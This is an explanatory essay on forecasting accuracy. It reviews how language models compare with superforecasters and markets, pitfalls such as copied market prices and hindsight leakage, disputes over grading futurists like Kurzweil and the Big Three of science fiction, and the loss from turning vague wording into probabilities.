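Hiring skilled forecasters to read a set of texts takes weeks and can cost thousands of dollars. Language models now do the same job in minutes. A typical system finds relevant articles and asks a model for a forecast based on them or on summaries of them. It usually repeats the forecast several times or with several models and combines the answers.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* tests a simple version of this approach. The news service AskNews supplied short summaries of 30 articles for each of 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Five times per question, each model considered what could raise or lower the probability, gave a range and then settled on a number. On the main set of questions, the median of the five answers from OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135. The small model GPT-4o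 mini scored 0.274, which is worse than always answering 50%.

The wording of the request also affected the scores. When the same models received the same news but had to write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event after it has happened, o3's score worsened to 0.199.

Metaculus uses a prompt that guards against the kind of overestimates found in the intelligence study. Before giving a probability, the model has to state how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the question could resolve each way. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. When a text warns of a crisis, this makes the model consider that the author may write about crises because they are interesting.

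Forecasts depend heavily on the texts a model is given, because models hold little information about most current questions. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket without any articles or prices. On the more recent questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always answering with the share of events that occurred would have scored about 0.216, so the information the models already held improved on this by only about 0.03.

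Little of this evidence concerns expert opinion, because the systems mostly read news. None of these studies measured how much forecasts improve when the model also gets essays or interviews. A researcher could find out by running the same system twice on each question, once with the news alone and once with the experts' texts added.

### How models compare with crowds and top forecasters

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, still outperformed every model on the ForecastBench benchmark. A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described a system whose performance on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters.

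Metaculus provides the cleanest comparison between people and automated forecasters, or bots, because it regularly asks both the same new questions. It combines the forecasts of its best bots and scores them against those of a team of professional forecasters. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval |
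|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – |

The last result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The professionals' large lead of 2025 has gone, and the remaining difference could easily be chance (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove the teams are equal, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Wilson also found that combining all 274 bots gave a score of −12.08, far worse than combining the best ten, so adding more models doesn't necessarily improve a combined forecast, and the same applies to columnists.

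Models have probably caught up on ForecastBench as well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information on each, combines forecasts from several models, and has another model review the reasoning before giving a final probability. On questions taken from forecasting websites and prediction markets, it ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time.

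Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, so the Institute has to estimate how the same people would do on later questions. Those forecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. The Institute acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. The objection about timing doesn't apply to the Metaculus professionals' results, because they answered the same questions as the bots at the same time.

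Other contests have given similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus tournament then under way. De Neufville works with a company that makes one such system, but warns that these contests are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thought that specialized systems equaled or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind.

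Alexander describes two weaknesses of models that matter when forecasting from expert texts. In tests about a year earlier, models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a trade deal is if the opposition wins, than on ordinary ones. The researchers who ran the tests expect gradual improvement, but many experts' most useful claims are conditional, as Evans's was. Both models and top human forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI solved one. Someone forecasting AI from experts' essays should therefore be slow to replace a confident specialist's view with a model's.

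The contests also mostly use questions that resolve within months. All of Metaculus's spring questions resolved between January and May 2026, while experts' essays are often about events years away. Good results on short-term questions are only weak evidence about performance on long-term ones.

### Copied market prices

A model can get a good score without extracting any information from the texts if its input also includes a prediction market's price. For each market question, ForecastBench gives participants the price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

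Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used ForecastBench's public data to work out what score a participant would get by repeating the price. The benchmark converts a Brier score B, adjusted for how hard the questions were, into an index:

Index = (1 − √B) × 100

Always answering 50% scores 50 on the index, where higher is better. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9, so the models' own reasoning made their forecasts worse than the price alone.

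Of the 527 entries that Dominus could test, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was reliably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to reliably beating the market, with Brier scores better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017. Both had access to the market price. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, because a good forecaster may reach the same number independently.

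Using a market price makes sense for someone who wants the best forecast. *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* reports that the AIA system was less accurate than busy prediction markets, but that combining its forecast with the latest price was more accurate than the price alone. The price becomes a problem when a researcher wants to know what the experts' texts contributed. To show that the texts helped, the system has to forecast better with the texts and the price than with the price alone.

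Leaving the price out of the prompt may not be enough, because a system can find it while searching. The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and the system did about as well as the market. Good Judgment notes that, according to its explanation for one forecast, the system had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Columnists also quote betting odds, so a researcher has to remove those passages or choose questions that have no market.

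Markets also absorb new information faster than models as the outcome approaches. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found this in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which gave every model the same articles and current prices for 1,367 events. This may matter less for essays, which rarely contain the latest news.

### Hindsight leakage

Testing a forecasting system on past events is quick because the answers are already known, but information about those answers can leak to the model. The model may have read about the outcome during training, or a search may return an article updated after the event. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several claims that models match superforecasters for this reason. Those claims are based on questions that had already resolved, and many of the papers report that information leaked into their tests.

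The study of 464 Metaculus questions checked whether the news articles leaked outcomes. For 334 questions, the news service searched its archive afterward for articles with early enough dates. For the other 130, it collected articles on the day the question opened, when nobody could have known the outcome. The models did about equally well on both sets, which suggests that any leak was small. But with only 130 questions in the second set, the check could have missed a moderate one.

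Training data are harder to control. Li and colleagues call a question "post-cutoff" if it resolved on or after June 30, 2025, a date they meant to fall after the training data for all their Claude models ended. But their table shows that the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.6 run to January 2026, so the model could have learned some of the answers. It scored 0.189, no better than the 0.183 scored by Claude Opus 4.1, whose data end in March 2025, so the mistake probably made little difference here. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. In earlier research that Li and colleagues cite, models told to forget recent events did not behave like models that had never learned of them.

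Old expert texts are awkward to use as evidence for a fresh forecast. Every current model was trained on text about what happened in Iran after 2006, so asking one for a forecast from Stratfor's outlook for that year would not show how useful the outlook was. A model trained only on earlier text would be a fairer choice, but no capable model has training data that ends that early.

The safest test uses questions that are still open. Yang and colleagues take their questions from active markets and record each model's forecast before the event. Metaculus also hides the professionals' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. For expert texts, a researcher can save the essays and search results on the day of the forecast, record the probabilities with and without the essays, and wait for the outcomes. This takes months or years, as it did when Lehner's team coded the 2011 forecasts in advance.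 But later edits to the texts and memory of the outcomes can't affect the result.

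## Deciding whether a vague prediction came true: the record in technology

Even a forecast recorded in advance can be scored wrongly years later, because its wording may leave unclear whether the event happened. The grader has to decide what the event means, what the deadline was, and how close the outcome must be to count. Lehner's raters made these decisions without seeing the original document. In technology, graders often know who made the predictions, and some grade their own.

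How leniently a grader reads predictions can by itself change the score greatly. In an evaluation of well-known futurists, Luu also graded nine predictions that the programmer Steve Yegge made in 2004. Luu gave them 4.5 points out of 9 (50%) on a strict reading, and 7 or 8 points (78% or 89%) when giving credit for getting the direction right.

### Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86%, a figure he repeated in an interview with Fortune (2017). Luu graded 59 of Kurzweil's predictions and found 4 correct, or 7%.

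Kurzweil and Luu graded different lists. Luu used one from Wikipedia that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, a business partner of Kurzweil's, had cited in support of the 86%. It includes many predictions for 2019, which Kurzweil's count leaves out and which were harder to get right because they looked twenty years ahead. It also shortens Kurzweil's wording. Some of the 79-point gap therefore comes from differences between the lists rather than from the grading. But the lists overlap, and the table shows five predictions for 2009 that appear in both in some form.

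| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's verdict | Luu's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cables are disappearing | Correct, because wireless connections are spreading | No, because cables were nowhere near disappearing even in 2022 |
| People use computer displays built into eyeglasses | Correct, because companies sell them and some army units have them | No, because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999 |
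| Computers range in size from rings and pins to books | Essentially correct, because many small devices have displays | No, because only the book-sized ones existed |
| Interest in neural networks and genetic algorithms is increasing | Correct, because advanced pattern recognition uses such methods | No, because the surge of interest in neural networks came in 2012 |
| A $1,000 computer performs a trillion calculations per second | Correct, with a suitable graphics card | Not scored: "technically true", but a poor measure of performance |

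Kurzweil has the better case on cables. He points out that "are disappearing" does not mean "have disappeared". The Wikipedia list also contains a separate prediction that cables will have almost completely disappeared by 2019, so the 2009 prediction must have meant something less. But on this reading, almost any growth in wireless devices would make the 2009 prediction true.

Luu has the better case on eyeglasses. If a few military users are enough, the prediction was already true when Kurzweil made it, so he can't get credit for foresight. This suggests that graders should reject any reading under which the event had already happened when the author wrote.

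The disagreement about small computers partly results from how Wikipedia summarized the book. Kurzweil wrote that computers with high-resolution displays would come in many sizes, the smallest like a ring, a pin or a credit card and the largest like a thin book. In Wikipedia's summary, people use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards *and* books, and Luu marked this wrong because only one of the four was true. But Kurzweil's own verdict is generous, because none of his examples is as small as a ring. They are a music player not much larger than a credit card, a wrist computer and a jacket with a display in the sleeve.

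The last row shows how a strict grader can lower a score without marking any prediction wrong. Luu excluded the prediction because it used a bad measure, which removed a success from the count. Luu acknowledges that a more inclusive grader could count three more successes, for a total of 7 out of 62, or 11%.

Words for frequency cause the same trouble as words for probability. Kurzweil defends his prediction that people would commonly use translating telephones by pointing to Jibbigo, a phone app that translated speech between English and Spanish from October 2009. Luu thought such translation was hopeless in 2010 and still "comically bad" more than a decade later. Kurzweil was judging whether people could buy the product, while Luu was judging whether it worked well. A grader could avoid the problem by deciding beforehand that "common" means, say, a quarter of phone owners using it every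 month.

Kurzweil rated predictions "essentially correct" if they had missed their date but he expected them to come true within a few years. He had predicted that supercomputers would reach 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion calculations per second, by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of that speed, and IBM planned to start running a 20-petaflop one in 2012. Kurzweil argues that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, not by three years. He applies the same reasoning to his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse like a person, by 2029. He says that if one passes in 2033, Kapor wins the money but Kurzweil's vision is "essentially correct".

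Marking a prediction correct when the event happened late is a fair answer to someone who thinks the technology is impossible, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide when to invest in it. A grader can serve both readers by recording how late the event was, for example three years late on a forecast made about a decade ahead.

### Nine volunteers and 172 predictions

Independent graders gave Kurzweil scores between these extremes. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who researches predictions about AI, asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine volunteers he recruited himself rated them true or weakly true 42% of the time and false or weakly false 46% of the time. A second group, recruited through a website, gave 30% and 57%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil could not claim to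 be right more than half the time, but was still an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

The 12-point difference between the groups may not reflect different standards, because volunteers chose how many predictions to rate. Luu calculates that the first group gave only about three ratings per prediction, and that only two people rated more than half of the list. A group that rated more of the easy predictions would have a higher percentage even if everyone used the same standard.

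Graders also disagree on how many predictions the book contains. In an earlier review, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and judged 102 of them (94%) entirely or essentially correct. Kurzweil later counted 147 and Armstrong 172, as they split the text into smaller pieces.

Splitting a passage into separate predictions can change its score. Armstrong's list included two neighboring sentences as separate predictions, one that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and one that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first false and the second true, for a score of 50%. As a single prediction about intelligent roads, the passage would probably have scored zero. Splitting also makes a record look larger than it is. A commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that one belief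 about faster chips can be turned into separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software, which will mostly succeed or fail together.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers and 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. Of the ratings, 52% were "false" and only 12% were "true". Luu thinks even 12% is too high. Volunteers could skip statements, so Luu thinks the total of all ratings means little and prefers to average the ratings for each statement. Only 3 of the 105 averages (about 3%) round to "true".

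Luu's method is biased because averaging the ratings pulls every statement toward the middle of the scale. If 29 volunteers call a statement true and five call it false, the average rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also reduces the share of false predictions, from 52% of the ratings to about 30% of the statements. To show what most volunteers thought, a grader should report the majority verdict on each statement and how many people disagreed. Skipping mattered little, because 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every statement, and leaving out the four who had skipped around did not change the percentages.

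### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Kurzweil became famous partly for his predictions, so we can't learn much from his record about people who think about the future but don't make a career of forecasting it. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, asked Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous as the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb used only their nonfiction. Choosing people famous for something other than forecasting reduces the risk of picking them because they turned out to be right, though a novelist whose imagined future now looks wrong may also be less likely to stay famous.

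For *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. Its staff searched the files for phrases typical of predictions and also read them by hand. Contractors helped grade each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". The graders also recorded how far ahead each prediction looked and how difficult it was, on a scale from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). The work took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers $5 for every entry they got corrected.

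Most predictions had no date, so Arb usually set a deadline using the average time span of the same author's dated predictions. The table uses figures from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for predictions at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" means 4 or 5 on Arb's scale. The last two columns show how much the results depend on the middle category.

| Predictions | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right without the middle category | Share right if it counts as wrong |
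|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov, all | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke, all | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein, all | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |
| Asimov, difficult | 10 | 11 | 7 | 48% | 36% |
| Clarke, difficult | 14 | 10 | 4 | 58% | 50% |
| Heinlein, difficult | 1 | 16 | 1 | 6% | 6% |

Karnofsky thinks this record is fine. He was most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in preparation, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. Heinlein looked unserious to him because many of Heinlein's correct predictions were obvious, such as that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky argues that if novelists' casual guesses did this well over 30 years or more, people should take today's forecasts of advanced AI seriously, because those forecasts rest on far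 more work.

Luu objects that Karnofsky repeatedly rounds up. Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, which Luu counts as wrong. Arb also marked as right some statements that Luu would not call predictions. One said that something "may well" happen, which remains true whatever happens. Another was mostly a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sports. A third said that the effects of pollution would become more apparent, which only continues an existing trend.

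The near misses matter less than the vague statements. Counting the whole middle category as wrong lowers the three writers' overall scores by only 3 to 9 points, though it lowers Asimov's score on difficult predictions by 12. Luu agrees that the three would still do much better than the professional futurists. The effect of the vague statements is harder to measure because Luu gives examples, not a count. If 8 of Asimov's 23 correct predictions were too vague to count, his score would fall further, from 35% to 26%.

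Neither Arb nor Luu handles "may well" satisfactorily. Arb gave it full credit if the event occurred, and Luu leaves such statements out. A reader could instead assign the phrase a probability. If "may well" means 50%, the Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the event occurs. A statement that something "will" happen then earns a better score than that if it is right and a worse one if it is wrong.

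The surrounding text can also change what a sentence predicts. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years. The first satellite went up eight years later, but Arb marked the prediction wrong. In the preceding passage, a couple discuss visiting an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon, so Arb took Heinlein to mean travel for ordinary people. Someone who saw only the sentence in a spreadsheet would probably have marked it right.

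Graders can also be too quick to dismiss a prediction. Leech, who led the work at Arb, describes often smirking at a claim and then realizing that it had come true under a different name. Old vocabulary makes a prediction sound absurd even when the technology it describes is now ordinary. A grader who already thinks little of an author may not look any further. Luu did not look up some of Kurzweil's predictions because Kurzweil's overall accuracy was so low that they would not matter. Hiding the author's name and rewriting each statement in current language would reduce these problems, though a rewrite can change the prediction.

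### Why a share of correct predictions is not a calibration score

All these percentages measure how often an author was right. They don't measure overconfidence, which also depends on how sure the author was, and Karnofsky did not ask Arb to record that. He also discusses *The Year 2000*, a well-known book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Later graders judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser took Kahn and Wiener to be 90% to 95% confident and concluded that they were grossly overconfident. If each forecast is read as 92.5%, the Brier score is 0.47, almost twice as bad as answering 50% every time. If each is read as 45%, the calibration is perfect and the score is 0.25. The outcomes are the same either way, so whether Kahn and Wiener look overconfident depends on how a reader interprets their prose.

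The share of correct predictions also depends on how hard they were. By his own count, the economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his public bets. Luu explains that Caplan mostly waits for someone to make an unrealistic claim and then bets against it, once offering odds of 100 to 1. This shows good judgment about which bets to accept, but it would never have produced an early prediction of the internet.

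Armstrong wrote that even 30% would be much better than chance, and commenters asked what chance was. Answering them requires a base rate for each prediction. Suppose an author boldly predicts ten events that everyone else gave a 5% chance each, and three of them happen. Forecasting 5% for all ten gives a Brier score of 0.27. If the author's wording implied 30%, the author scores 0.21, which is better than everyone else. If it implied 90%, the author scores 0.57, and readers who adopted that confidence would have been misled, despite the three successes.

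An author can't claim credit for boldness if only the safe predictions came true. Luu found that Kurzweil's successes on the Wikipedia list were mostly dull predictions, for example that the economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants would be widely used. Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality and self-driving cars were much bolder, and most of those for 2019 failed.

Arb tried to deal with this by using a difficulty scale, but across the three writers, 40% of the difficult predictions with a clear outcome were right, compared with 45% of the others. If the difficult ones had been much less probable, the gap should have been larger. For Asimov and Clarke, the difficult predictions were right more often than the others. One possible reason is that the graders knew the outcomes, and a correct prediction looks more prescient than a wrong one. The sample is also small, since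 only 62 difficult predictions had a clear outcome.

Opinions from the time would be a better guide to how difficult the predictions were. One commenter on Armstrong's results remembered reading Kurzweil's book in high school and marking in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few dozen copies marked this way would show, without hindsight, how surprising each prediction was in 1999.

In January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published predictions marked "BY" a certain date, "NET" (no earlier than) a certain date, or both, and Brooks (2023) describes how he grades them each year. Even though he grades his own predictions, the deadlines leave much less room for argument than "cables are disappearing" does. But they don't measure how difficult a prediction was. "NET 2019" was correct if the event did not happen during 2018, which is a very safe prediction for most new technologies.

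### Grading by machine

Grading predictions is slow, so people have begun to automate it. One unofficial project, last updated in November 2025, does this for the *All-In* podcast, whose hosts often make predictions. A program transcribes each episode, extracts the predictions and searches the web for what happened. It then labels each prediction right, wrong, ambiguous or inconclusive (not enough time has passed). Anyone can adapt the code to another podcast.

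Such a program can apply one standard to thousands of predictions, which no group of volunteers has managed, but it can also repeat the same mistake in all of them. If a host says that a company "is going to struggle", the program must choose a definition of struggling and a deadline. A search will more easily find reports that something happened than evidence that it didn't. It may also find the host's own later claim to have been right.

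To validate the program, a researcher would have to check each stage separately. The transcript has to attribute each prediction to the right host, and the extracted statement has to match what the host said, including any condition. To check the grading, at least two people should judge a random sample without seeing the program's labels or the speaker's name. Their agreement with each other shows how well any grader could do. Lehner's raters agreed on only 79% of the events that both could judge, so a program that matched one rater 79% of the time would do as well as the other rater.

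Simple agreement can be misleading when one answer is common. Of the predictions with a clear outcome in Arb's study, 56% were wrong, so a program that labeled every one "wrong" would agree with Arb 56% of the time. The researcher should therefore report separately how often the program recognizes successes and how often it recognizes failures. The test also needs enough predictions. If the program's true rate of agreement with people is 80%, a test on 10 predictions, as in Spicer's experiment with the Asimov article, can easily be off by 25 percentage points. With 100 predictions, the margin is about 8 points.

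Even a fairly accurate grading program can distort a very high or very low success rate. Suppose an author is right 7% of the time and the program mislabels one prediction in ten. It will label most of the successes correctly, but it will also mislabel failures amounting to about 9% of all predictions as successes, giving the author a score of about 16%. The correction for rater error that Lehner and colleagues used can remove this distortion, but only if the researcher has measured the program's error rate on predictions of the same kind.

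### Turning statements about AI into dates

Most predictions of when AI will match human abilities have not yet come due, so nobody can grade them. Researchers have instead converted them into dates and compared the dates. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala did this with a collection of 257 published predictions, 95 of which said when human-level AI would arrive. The rest included predictions with no date to extract, such as a plan to build an AI by scanning a human brain, or the conditional claim that cheap and easily copied AI would cause mass unemployment.

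The 95 statements gave different kinds of dates. "By 2030" suggests that the author thinks AI will probably arrive in 2030 or earlier, while "not before 2050" gives only the earliest year the author considers plausible. A coder who records 2030 and 2050 as estimates of the arrival date makes the first author's forecast look too late and the second's too early. It is safer to record the first as an upper limit and the second as a lower limit, as Brooks does with his two labels.

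Armstrong and Sotala found that over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing. They also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, which suggested that expertise was of little use. Grace (2016) found that this second result came from a spreadsheet error. The data had no column showing who was an expert, and they had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority rather than a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave detailed reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. Grace could find it because they had published their data, which is a good reason for anyone who codes predictions from prose to do the same.

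Some of the most influential claims about AI can't be turned into dates. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyzes five cases individually, including Kurzweil's book and John Searle's Chinese Room, an argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. A critic can test the reasoning behind a claim like Searle's, but there is no date for a coder to record.

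Surveys avoid much of this work by asking researchers for a number. In 2016, Grace's organization, AI Impacts, was preparing one that asked when AI would be able to do specific tasks, such as assembling a Lego kit from the instructions or working as a surgeon. All the answers to a question refer to the same task, and nobody has to guess whether the expert meant a prototype or a product. Surveys also reach people who would never write an essay about the future of AI.

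Even when experts give numbers, the event still has to be defined. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 among those asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but only in 2116 among those asked the same about every *occupation*. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. A coder who read "AI will be able to do all human work" in an essay could reasonably match it to either question. The survey's organizers can at least see the effect of the wording, because they know exactly what each group read.

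These forecasts are also too distant to score soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI surveys the same people repeatedly and includes questions about events only a few years away, so that researchers can check answers and see how opinions change. Researchers can find errors quickly when questions have short deadlines and clear resolution criteria. If forecasters give an event a 5% chance of happening within a year and it happens, their Brier score is 0.90, close to the worst possible, and nobody has to debate what the forecast meant. An essayist who called the same event "probably still some way off" could claim to have been essentially right.

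## How much is lost compared with asking experts for numbers

An analyst who works from essays has to reconstruct numbers that experts would have given directly in a survey, and this can go wrong in four ways. Suppose a political scientist thinks there is a 75% chance that a country's governing coalition will collapse by December, but writes only that a collapse is "likely". The official American range for that word is 55–80%, so even a reader who knows the scale can do no better than guess its midpoint, 67.5%. A reader who doesn't know the scale may take the word to mean 55%. A coder may also record the wrong event, for example by entering the 75% as the chance that the prime minister will resign, which the political scientist would have put at 45%. Finally, the political scientist thinks a military coup has a 3% chance but doesn't mention it, so the analyst has to guess a number they could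 have asked for in a survey.

These losses can be compared on one scale. If the expert is well calibrated, recording q instead of the expert's probability p raises the expected Brier score by

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² − p(1 − p) = (q − p)²

| Loss | Expert's belief | Number recorded | Expected increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding the belief to a word | 75% | 67.5% | 0.006 |
| Misreading the word | 75% | 55% | 0.040 |
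| Changing the event | 45% | 75% | 0.090 |
| Never seeing the forecast | 3% | 20% (a guess) | 0.029 |

The size of the loss depends on the example, but because the formula squares each error, a few large errors can matter more than many small ones. One error of 30 points counts as much as nine errors of 10 points.

If an expert is badly calibrated, a recording error can improve the score. Suppose events the expert puts at 90% happen only 70% of the time. A reader who records 80% instead lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.22. A study that compares extracted forecasts only with outcomes may therefore find no loss even though the readers misunderstood the expert.

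The fourth loss is that the analyst gets fewer forecasts, on subjects the authors chose. This loss, too, is easy to miss, because it doesn't affect the score of any forecast the analyst has.

### What misreading costs

Let p be the probability the author meant and p + e the number a reader records. If the reader's errors average zero, have variance s² and are unrelated to the outcome y, then

E[(p + e − y)²] = E[(p − y)²] + 2E[e(p − y)] + E[e²] = E[(p − y)²] + s²

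The middle term is zero, so the reader's error adds s² to the expected Brier score, however accurate the author is. Averaging the estimates of n readers whose errors are independent reduces the addition to s²/n. If a typical error is 20 points (s = 0.2), one reader adds 0.04 and the average of three adds 0.013.

An addition of 0.04 is large, equal to the whole advantage that the forecasts in the fourteen-document study had over a constant forecast. The readers in that study were more consistent, with agreement that implies an s of about 0.15. At that level, one reader adds 0.024 and three together add 0.008. The readers of classified reports in the prediction-market study disagreed more, so they probably added more.

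If all the readers also assign an author's words a probability that is too high by b, the total addition is b² + s²/n. With a shared error of 10 points (b = 0.1) and s = 0.2, the addition is 0.023 for three readers and stays above 0.01 however many readers there are. Some shared error is unavoidable near 0 and 1, because misreadings there are mostly toward the middle of the scale.

Mean absolute error doesn't capture the accuracy lost to random misreading. Suppose two readers record 20% and 80% for an event that occurs. Their absolute errors are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5, the same as the error of their average forecast of 50%. Their Brier scores average 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the average forecast. Stastny and Lehner report that averaging their readers before or after scoring made no substantive difference, but for absolute error on a yes-or-no question it can't make any. Anyone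 measuring what is lost in extraction should therefore use the Brier score and report how many readers each number comes from.

### Rounding nearly 900,000 forecasts

The best evidence on rounding comes from Friedman and colleagues, who used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the team that won IARPA's forecasting tournament. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 numerical forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers made these forecasts vaguer by dividing the probability scale into bins and moving each forecast to the middle of its bin.

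With two bins, every forecast becomes 25% or 75%. This represents phrases such as "we assess" and "we judge", which show little more than that the author thinks a statement is probably true. The 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, for example, used "we assess" for its claim that Baghdad had started making chemical weapons again. Three bins represent low, moderate and high confidence, which readers often treat as probabilities. Seven bins represent words such as "unlikely" and "very likely". Friedman and colleagues tested both the official ranges for these words and seven ranges of equal width.

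Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers calculated one Brier score per question for each group of forecasters. The table shows how much rounding worsened these scores on average across questions, with the median in parentheses.

| Forecasters | Average Brier score with numbers | Official seven terms | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
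| All | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters (top 2%) | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Every group lost accuracy at every level, and the best forecasters lost the most. The 562% loss is so large partly because superforecasters' scores were often close to zero. If they give an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, their Brier score is 0.0004. With two bins, the forecast becomes 25% and the score 0.0625, which is more than 150 times as high but only 0.06 higher.

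The ends of the scale also explain why superforecasters lose much less accuracy with the official terms than with seven equal bins. Their score on the median question was 0.032. The best possible score is 0.0625 with two equal bins, 0.028 with three and 0.005 with seven. The lowest official term covers only 1–5%, so its midpoint of 3% allows a score of 0.0009. An expert who is often nearly sure and usually right therefore loses much less accuracy on a scale with narrow categories at the ends than on one with equal categories.

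Rounding sometimes helped ordinary forecasters when they were nearly certain, because it made overconfident forecasts less extreme. For forecasts below 15% or above 85%, it improved the score on the median question by 0.5% but made the average score 3.4% worse. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, rounding these forecasts improved both the median and the average.

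For each question, Friedman and colleagues also found the smallest number of bins at which the median loss was no longer statistically detectable. That number averaged 6.1 and exceeded seven for 42% of questions. The same calculation for each person gave an average of 11.3 bins for superforecasters. When people could type any percentage, about half of their forecasts were multiples of ten and another quarter were other multiples of five, so most people were using closer to 20 categories than 100.

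After accounting for accuracy, neither education nor scores on numeracy and reasoning tests predicted how many bins a person could use. An hour of probability training did, as did working in a group; the project assigned both at random. People who answered more questions also seemed to use more bins, but this may be partly because small losses are easier to detect in a larger sample.

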